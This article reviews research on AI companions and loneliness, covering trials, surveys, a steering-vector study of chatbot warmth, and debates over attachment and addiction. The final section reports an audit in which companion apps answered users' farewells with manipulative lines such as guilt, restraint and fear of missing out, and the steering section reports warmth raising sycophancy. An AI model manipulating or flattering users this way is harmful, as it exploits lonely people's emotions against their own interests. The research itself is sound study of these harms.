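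The researchers then looked at about 6,000 heavy users over three months. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day was included from then on. Heavy users' conversations contained more signs of emotion than those of randomly chosen voice users. In this analysis and the trial, most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

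A survey of 4,076 users found smaller differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be distressed if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone. Because Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, those people may well include some of the users most attached to ChatGPT's voice.

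If dependence is concentrated in a few people, a trial of 981 volunteers is poorly suited to finding it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week, so a random sample of 981 users would include one or two such people.

### Relief in the moment

Several short experiments support the idea that companions ease loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran some of them, which he summarises in the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). People felt less lonely after talking to a companion than after watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using an ordinary AI assistant. Talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief seemed to depend mainly on whether people felt heard, and less on how well the companion conversed.

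When people used a companion every day for a week, each session made them feel less lonely, but the benefits did not build up. De Freitas calls this "acute rather than durable relief". A user may feel better after talking to a companion in the evening and wake up just as lonely the next day, because the person they miss still hasn't called.

Most longer trials have not found a lasting benefit. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 Americans to chat with Replika or to play Wordle and other *New York Times* word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants submitted screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did the task 6.6 days a week on average. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (which includes belonging and satisfaction with friendships), or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

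This trial has the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked, but with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The researchers also asked the Replika group not to share sensitive information, to protect them. People who can't confide in a companion may get less comfort from it and be less likely to become dependent on it.

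In another trial, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with a randomly chosen fellow student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The researchers registered their plan in advance, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards.

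De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both objections are fair if the aim is to compare text from a person with text from a machine. But human company is useful to a lonely student partly because another student can become a friend or introduce them to other people.

The main exception is a six-week trial, also co-written by De Freitas, in which college students who received a wellness companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. Students given any new app might report improvement because they expect it to help. The app was also built to improve well-being, so the results may not apply to companions built mainly to keep people talking.

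### Lonely people seek companions

Trials that assign a companion at random deliberately remove people's reasons for choosing one, so researchers have to study those reasons in people who choose for themselves. Users' own words suggest that loneliness is often one of the reasons. One person on Replika's Reddit forum had been losing friends, lived on a fixed income, and wanted to know whether the app could help and was worth the cost.

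De Freitas cites a survey that classed 90% of 1,006 student Replika users as lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the Replika use came first, so Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* If loneliness leads people to chatbots, a rise in someone's loneliness in March should predict more chatbot use in July, and if chatbots make people lonelier, a rise in use should predict more loneliness over the same period.

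The researchers found some evidence that people who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for social purposes, and that people who used chatbots more later felt more isolated. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more no longer predicted feeling less connected.

Elizabeth Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a modest effect of chatbots would appear first in a passing feeling like isolation. This is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, which is less reliable, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. With two measures and two directions to test, one of the four results could easily be due to chance. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots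 is better supported because it appeared with both measures.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants lived in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them completed all four surveys. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. The researchers also recorded breakups, moves and other major events, which helps address some of the obvious alternative explanations. However, a slowly fading friendship might not count as a major event, and it could still lead someone to use a chatbot and later leave them lonelier.

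A study of 1,131 Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, found that the link between use and well-being depends on the user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that heavy use went with lower well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had come mainly for companionship. Heavier use had at first seemed to go with higher well-being, and people who used Character.AI intensely and felt proud of it or found it meaningful were doing well.

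Just under 12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but slightly over half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". A subset of 244 users donated chats, more than 80% of which were about emotional or social support. A survey that only asks people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss many who use it as a companion.

People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things also had lower well-being. The researchers found this striking because confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being. However, the sensitive topics included emotional distress and suicidal thoughts, which people who are suffering have more of to talk about, so willingness to discuss them may partly measure how unhappy people already were. Since the study surveyed people only once, it does not establish the claim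 that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse."

### A year of posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2026, is the largest attempt to separate companions' effects from their users' existing problems. The researchers compared Reddit posts from the year before and the year after people first wrote in a Replika forum. They identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", and used software trained on posts from Reddit's loneliness and mental health forums to find similar language elsewhere.

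The researchers couldn't assign people to use Replika, so they compared Reddit users who used it with similar users who didn't. A statistical model used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely they were to start using Replika, and the researchers grouped people with similar probabilities. Someone who had posted a lot about depression before using Replika would then be compared with similar people who hadn't used it. This left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of 5,657 to 6,770 people each. One group had posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, the smallest had posted about voice assistants, and the third hadn't posted about AI assistants at all.

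Matching can't remove every difference, so the researchers also subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. This cancels any constant differences between the groups. After people began posting about Replika, their language became lonelier by about half a percentage point relative to all three comparison groups. Language suggestive of suicidal thoughts also increased, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Other changes could be positive, such as more attention to other people in their writing.

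Most of the gap in lonely language comes from people without Replika sounding less lonely over time. Lonely language fell by between 0.30 and 0.47 in the comparison groups, on the paper's measure of change, and rose by only 0.03 among Replika users. Perhaps Replika kept its users from recovering as others did, or perhaps people whose loneliness is likely to last are more inclined to get a companion, a difference their earlier posts didn't reveal.

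The timing is also uncertain, because someone's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they downloaded the app, and they may start posting because something has gone wrong. The researchers identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025, a period that includes Replika's removal of erotic roleplay. Some of the lonely language could be grief over the company's decision rather than harm from talking to a companion.

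| Study | Design | Comparison group | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised trial, 981 people | Other modes and topics, all with ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No significant effect of condition; heavier users did worse |
| Phang and colleagues | Analysis of conversations, with a survey | Random sample of voice users | 3 months | More emotional conversations among heavy users; small differences in survey answers |
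| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised trial, 183 people | Word games | 21 days, with a follow-up 4 weeks later | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Short experiments | YouTube, journaling, an AI assistant, a human stranger | One session to one week | Relief after each session, which did not build up |
| Li and colleagues | Randomised trial with students | Another student, or journaling | Repeated daily contact | The other student helped most; chatbot no better than journaling |
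| Folk and Dunn | Four surveys of over 2,000 adults | Participants who used chatbots less | 12 months | Loneliness predicted use; use predicted loneliness on one of two measures |
| Character.AI study reported by Stanford HAI | Survey of 1,131 users, 244 with transcripts | Users with larger social networks or other motives | One point in time | Heavy use went with lower well-being among people with few confidants |
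| Yuan and colleagues | Matched comparison of Reddit posts, 1,984 Replika users | Users of other chatbots, of voice assistants, and of neither | One year before and after | Lonelier and more suicidal language relative to all three groups |

### Whether companions displace people

AI companions could displace human contact by taking up time. Ten minutes a day with Replika leaves plenty of time for friends, so the word-games trial couldn't detect much displacement of this kind. Someone who spends four hours a day with a companion has to give something up, although it might be television rather than time with people. A companion could also satisfy the wish for company that would otherwise have led a lonely person to call someone.

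The word-games trial provides slight evidence against this second possibility. After one week, the Replika group wanted someone to talk to, support or company more than the word-games group did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The difference was almost the same after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the third. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify people, so some participants may have wanted more of Replika's company.

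Companions can also help people reconnect with each other. In another 2026 experiment, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and her colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation. Dunn thinks preparing this way helps people work out how to begin. If Mara helps the user work out the first sentence of her text to Anna, it could bring the sisters closer. The experiment doesn't show that AI is better for this than a friend or a sheet of paper, since the comparison group didn't rehearse at all.

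The strongest evidence on the other side comes from taking AI away. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial met more people in person during the two weeks without it, partly because they asked other people for help. This suggests that AI may displace small practical requests, like asking a colleague how to do something, more easily than evenings with close friends. A companion that gives good advice about a user's sister could likewise replace a call to a friend.

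De Freitas regards the ChatGPT trial and the year-long study as the strongest evidence that AI replaces human company, but says that neither had a non-AI control group. That criticism is only partly fair to the year-long study. It lacked random assignment, but about 70% of its participants weren't using chatbots socially at any given time, so it had plenty of people to compare with those who were.

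People were already talking to each other less before chatbots could hold a conversation. A 2026 analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 every year between 2005 and 2019, a 28% drop over the period. AI companions didn't cause that decline, but they arrived when many people were already having fewer conversations.

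### Habit, attachment and dependence

Replika was less habit-forming than word games for people randomly assigned to one or the other. Guingrich and Graziano contacted the participants again four weeks after the word-games trial ended, and 65 from each group replied. Of these, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika after the trial, compared with 40 (62%) who had kept playing the word games. At the follow-up, 6 were still using Replika and 26 were still playing.

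This is good evidence against the idea that nearly anyone who tries a companion gets hooked, but much weaker evidence about people who seek one out. Continued use is also a poor measure of dependence, since the 26 people still doing word puzzles were presumably not distressed when they missed one. Someone who couldn't sleep without talking to Replika would matter more than all 26, but would count only as one of the six who carried on.

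Other studies found that newcomers don't automatically become attached to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano describe one from 2021 in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less, told it less about themselves and didn't come to see it as a friend. In a more recent five-week study of 149 people, those encouraged to discuss personal and emotional matters with a modern chatbot every day became more attached to it, but not more dependent on it.

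People who choose companions can become much more attached. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The Replika averages are bound to look high because most people the app disappointed are no longer active users.

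De Freitas argues that such bonds can be healthy, drawing on two ideas from research on children and parents. A safe haven is someone a person turns to for comfort when upset. A secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go out and do other things. He acknowledges that the evidence that companions comfort people is stronger than the evidence that they give people this confidence. The distinction helps distinguish reliance from dependence, because a companion that is only a safe haven can become the one place where its user feels all right.

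In the word-games trial, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (ρ = 0.40), and people who saw it as more humanlike tended to report a larger effect on their relationships (ρ = 0.52), which they mostly thought was good. But seeing Replika as humanlike didn't predict their scores on the separate measure of social health. Perhaps they noticed benefits that the questionnaire missed, or perhaps people who warm to a companion overestimate its benefits. Guingrich and Graziano also found no sign that people with more mental health problems, loneliness or low self-esteem reported larger effects, although only 31 people in the Replika group were in that category.

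### What users say they gain

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users and studied Reddit posts. One user had lost his partner and told everything to a Character.AI chatbot playing a celebrity whose positive outlook reminded him of her. Another liked that his companion "responds instantly and never judges", which helped him think about his feelings when he was under stress. A third started because friends who used companions found them fun and said they helped with loneliness. Users also said that practising social situations gave them confidence, but some worried about relying on their companions too much or withdrawing from other people.

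The researchers recruited mostly through forums for companion fans, which people who tried an app and hated it are unlikely to visit. Interviews also can't show whether the bereaved man would have recovered sooner by joining a support group. But he may not have had one to join, or may not have been ready to talk to strangers about his partner. Many people compare a companion with having nobody to talk to at that moment, and the short experiments suggest they are right that it helps by that standard.

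Dunn, whose findings are among the more worrying, takes a similar view. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, as long as they don't replace proper food. She also says nobody knows yet whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who have the most to gain from company and may be the most easily drawn away from other people.

A few users may get a much larger benefit than comfort. In the survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote in answer to an open question that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A survey can't verify this, and the same kind of system has encouraged self-harm in other conversations. But if it is true of even some of the 30, the effect is rare enough that a trial of 183 people would probably miss it, just as a trial of 981 would struggle to find the few who become dependent.

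## The British trial that varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship

A more engaging voice made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. In a larger British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared versions of one model whose behaviour towards people ranged from cold and formal to eager for friendship. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions were sadder when their conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI company, but their emotional and social health was no better.

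Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. They wanted to vary relationship-seeking behaviour. They use the term for acting human, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have lived through things, and for building a bond by confiding in the user and showing a personal interest in them. If a user asked whether to text her sister, a strongly relationship-seeking Mara might say that she had been worrying about it all day and had once lost touch with a sister of her own, while a relationship-avoiding Mara might only list a few considerations.

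### How a steering vector works

Kirk and colleagues varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship by changing the model's internal calculations. Developers can also make a chatbot warmer by rewriting its instructions, but a user can often undo this by asking it to behave differently.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Some directions in these lists correspond roughly to qualities of the reply, such as friendliness. A steering vector is a list of the same length that points in one of these directions. The researchers added theirs at one of the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download:

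h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for its strength. If the first number in h is 2.0 and the first in v is 0.4, a λ of 0.5 changes the number in h to 2.2. The model behaves as usual when λ is 0, strongly seeks a relationship when it is +1 and avoids one when it is −1.

To find v, the researchers had language models write thousands of short exchanges, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then used about 15,900 training examples to adjust v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

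The model's behaviour was hard for users to override. When simulated users asked it in mid-conversation to act like a close friend or more like a tool, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on written instructions. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

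But the vector also changed how much the model agreed with people. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. *Psychological steering of large language models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) found a similar problem with a related method, which controlled a model's personality traits fairly precisely but tended to shift several together. Some of the effects of the warm versions may therefore come from the model agreeing more with people. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels suggest that this matters, because agreement made people more certain they were right, while a warm tone made no difference.

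### A month of weekday conversations

The trial began with 2,028 British adults who, as a group, matched the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in the spring of 2025 and earned £12 an hour plus bonuses. Of these, 1,820 reached the final session. Only about a third of the participants had used AI for company, emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

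The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotions and personal lives, and half to debate proposals on British government policy, with the model arguing in favour. A random half of the participants had a model with memory. GPT-4o summarised each of their conversations, and the software added the summaries to the model's instructions. For everyone else, the model started afresh each day.

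Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. They came from the same recruitment pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between one session and four weeks are weaker evidence than comparisons within either study.

Like the ChatGPT trial, the four-week study had no group without AI. Its main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, which the researchers had made colder than usual.

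### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (getting pleasure from it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may enjoy betting less each year and still feel a growing urge to bet.

After every conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how likeable and engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing was due to the cold versions. Participants found the two equally helpful throughout.

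The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People with the warm versions scored 6 points higher on average. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster for people with warmer versions. At the end of the month, people with the warm versions were also 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

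Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment grows. They think something different happened here because people also felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm versions. That argument is reasonable, but sadness at an ending is an imperfect measure of wanting. People can be sad on the last day of a holiday without craving another one. Most of the rise in distress also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. The question about future companionship is a closer measure of wanting, but it recorded what people expected to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

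The researchers included one test of behaviour, at the end of the study, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In all, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% did so there, but this is one of the comparisons that random assignment does not support.

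In the four-week study, participants were most likely to say goodbye to a moderately warm model. Overall, though, goodbye rates did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, perhaps because they had hoped for a kinder reply. At every other setting, the figure was 3.5% or less.

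### The strongest effects came from moderate warmth

Participants' engagement, attachment, demand for future companionship and sense that the model was a friend all peaked at λ = 0.5, and people found the model less appealing at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way. Since the trial tested only five settings, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

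Ordinary chatbots have been moving towards that level. The researchers gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as their steered Llama at λ = 0.28, roughly halfway between its normal behaviour and the peak. This analysis used one reply per prompt and an automated grader, and it predates the models that most people use now. The scores also don't account for the persona instructions and memory that a companion company would add.

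Kirk and colleagues suspect that training on approval has contributed to the trend, because raters judge early, when warmth is most appealing. In this trial, the warm versions' advantage in engagement over the cold ones was nearly three times as large after one session as after twenty. A developer who compared them after only one session could not have known that people would come to like the colder versions more.

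### Health, mood and memory

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough that the trial could have detected much smaller effects than the comparison of Replika with word games could, and they make a large average benefit or harm from warmth over one month unlikely.

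Immediately after a conversation, people felt about 2.5 points better if they had talked to a warm version rather than a cold one. This advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better health. De Freitas's experiments with daily companion use showed the same pattern.

People who talked about emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated government policy (−0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group had better emotional health and the emotional group had about the same, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit but did no direct harm. That interpretation relies on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them. It is also unclear why debating policy would improve emotional health.

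Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants could easily tell whether the model had it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose model had memory gave an average answer of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for those whose model did not. Memory did not make the model more likeable, more engaging or better for people's health. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and more conscious (by 4.5 points).

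Among people whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with the warm versions believed it remembered them better, by 13 points. De Freitas had objected that the chatbot in the student trial might have done better if it remembered earlier conversations. These results suggest that memory would have made little difference, at least over a few weeks. However, four weeks is a short time to build a shared history, and half the participants spent it debating policy, where remembering details of someone's life is of little use. Someone who has told Mara about her family for two years may value its memory much more.

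### Beliefs about friendship and consciousness

Warmth had its largest effect on how people saw the model. On a scale from tool to friend, people who used the warm versions placed it 14.5 points closer to friend, although participants on average still considered it more of a tool. The difference appeared within a week and hardly changed afterwards.

At the end of the month, people with the warm versions also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seemed during use. They rated AI 4.9 points higher across a set of questions about whether it really is conscious, has emotions, is self-aware and can feel pleasure or pain. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious and couldn't feel these things. In the single-session study, warmth had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later.

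This experimental result supports Marchegiani's premise that talking to conversational AI tends to make people believe it has humanlike attributes. But participants' impression that the AI was conscious changed about twice as much as their belief that it was, so the builder who rejected the belief but kept the feeling may be an extreme case of a common gap between the two.

### One additional person in 23

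An average could hide a few people who were affected badly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own answers changed. They estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23% who liked the model less but were sadder to stop as showing signs of dependency. To compare the warm and cold versions, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine:

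number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it).

For warmth, the answer was 23, meaning that about one more person in every 23 fitted the pattern with the warm versions than with the cold ones. That is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25% of people with the warm versions fitted the pattern, compared with 21% of those with the cold ones.

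The number needed to harm fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotions with a warm version to people who debated policy with a cold one. The rates would be roughly 27% and 18%, or three people in 11 instead of two. Since this comparison changes both the model and the topic, it doesn't show how warmth affects people who are already discussing their emotions. Warmth alone and emotional topics alone each had a number needed to harm of 23, which is a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. If the two effects simply added together, the difference would be about 8.7 points, or one person in 11 or 12, which is close to the combined figure.

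The researchers assigned both warmth and topic at random, so these are fair estimates of how many extra people fitted the pattern. The evidence for the figure of 23 is modest, though. Its p-value was 0.025 in a test for an increase only, which corresponds to 0.05 in the more common test for a change in either direction.

It is less clear what fitting the pattern means, partly because the classification uses only the direction of each change. Someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 counts the same as someone who came to dislike the model and dreaded losing it. The warm versions also started with higher ratings, so they had further to fall. A person whose rating drops from 90 to 80 still likes the model more than one whose rating rises from 50 to 60, but only the first can count as showing signs of dependency. A fifth of the people who talked to a deliberately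 cold chatbot also fit the pattern, so much of what it picks up is probably ordinary variation in how people answer four weekly questions.

The harm in this trial's "number needed to harm" is a pair of trends in questionnaire answers, rather than a medical event such as a stroke. Kirk and colleagues did not measure whether people who showed these trends lost sleep, neglected friends, or tried and failed to stop using the chatbot.

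### What counts as attachment or addiction

Those omissions matter by the standards of a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published or posted between 2010 and 2025, and concluded that the evidence does not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

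The reviewers define both attachment and problematic use strictly. A true attachment has four functions: the safe haven and secure base in De Freitas's argument, wanting to stay close to someone, and distress when separated from them. Liking a chatbot or using it often is not enough. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm.

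De Freitas disagrees about attachment. He argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. His evidence for closeness includes a study of 14 Replika users who made the app part of their routine at lunch or before bed. But the signs come from different studies, so they don't establish that the same people show all four. A bedtime chat could also be a habit, like reading. Still, few studies set out to test for all four signs, so a review that requires them will tend to find too little evidence even if some users are attached.

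The reviewers had lost the detailed records of their original search, so other researchers can't check how they narrowed down the results. They then verified every source, dropped two, added one they had missed, and describe the final set as incomplete. Also, twelve studies that fail to show addiction are only weak evidence that nobody is addicted.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research led by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, which found that some people use chatbots in addictive ways that affect their daily lives. The research suggests that chatbots feed addiction by granting almost any request instantly, and that their design may be part of the cause.

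Sceptics reply that a questionnaire that assumes addiction can easily find it. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on the criteria for substance use disorders, and compares them to earlier attempts to treat everyday behaviour as illness. Such a scale might give high scores both to a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day and feels lost when it goes down and to someone who can't sleep without talking to a companion. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) also warns that some measures of AI dependence may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a useful tool.

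*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) points out that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Many studies still borrow the framework of behavioural addiction, but others choose their words more carefully. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) uses the term "problematic emotional dependence", which includes loss of control and continued use despite bad consequences, but stresses that its scores are neither diagnoses nor estimates of how common the problem is.

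### Whether the trial and the review conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "attachment". Kirk and colleagues use it for sadness when conversations end, feeling understood, relying on the AI and being comfortable confiding in it. The sadness is a mild form of separation distress. In one of their questions about reliance, they asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is close to asking whether they treated it as a safe haven. They did not ask whether the AI was a secure base, giving people the confidence to do other things. A participant could score highly on every measure and still give up the model on the last day without difficulty.

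Kirk and colleagues are also cautious about claiming addiction. They note that severe dependence involves pursuing something despite harm, whereas their participants got no measurable benefit. They suggest the danger may be that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. The trial offers little evidence for that either, since people with the warm versions had no worse social health. But like the word-games trial, it involved too little daily use to test the idea well.

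The trial and the review are therefore compatible on the main points. Making a chatbot warmer can cause people to miss it more and want more AI company, even if researchers lack good evidence that such feelings amount to a true attachment or an addiction. The two conflict over whether a quarter of the people with the warm versions should be called dependent, even tentatively. The review's standard seems better here, because people in the trial could be counted as dependent without showing any difficulty in stopping.

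A better test would examine what happens after people lose a companion. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes looking for people who repeatedly struggle to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, and whose distress lasts or disrupts their lives. Suppose two people were equally fond of GPT-4o and equally upset when OpenAI retired it in February. One was talking to friends and using another model within a fortnight, while the other was still missing work in June. Both might have scored the same on a questionnaire about closeness in January, but only the second would meet the proposed criterion. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim to have identified a new disorder.

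## What companion apps say when users try to leave

Users of companion apps decide for themselves when to leave, whereas researchers made that decision for participants in the British trial. Some apps respond to a user's goodbye by trying to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often this happens and tested whether it works.

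Users can close an app without saying goodbye, so De Freitas and colleagues first checked how often they say it. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of those with the wellness companion Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Among the longest conversations, the figure passed 50%. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. That may be true, but they searched entire conversations, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain a word like "bye".

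When a user says goodbye before closing the app, a company that wants people to stay can use the companion's reply to try to keep them there. The company gets no warning if the user closes the app without saying anything.

### The audit of six apps

The researchers picked six popular companion apps from the Google Play Store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They included Flourish as a contrast because it sold no premium extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

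The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They recorded the companion's reply and repeated this 200 times for each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations so that memory of earlier conversations could not affect the result. Two of the researchers then read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six kinds.

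| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the previous subject | 3% |

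The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. Excluding Flourish, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative, which is why *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports "nearly 40%" for five apps.

The study's abstract instead gives a rate of 43% for all 1,200 farewells across the six apps, but 374 is only 31% of 1,200. The rate is 43% for the four apps other than Chai and Flourish, so the abstract's figure may come from an earlier stage of the work, though De Freitas and colleagues don't explain it. The 37.4% figure is the better one to quote, along with the wide range it covers.

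### Saying goodbye to Jessie

The researchers then ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults (3,300 according to their abstract). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. They then saw a pop-up saying that their required time was over and asking them to choose a farewell to send. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either a plain goodbye from Jessie or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could press a button to leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for extra time but were not told about it beforehand.

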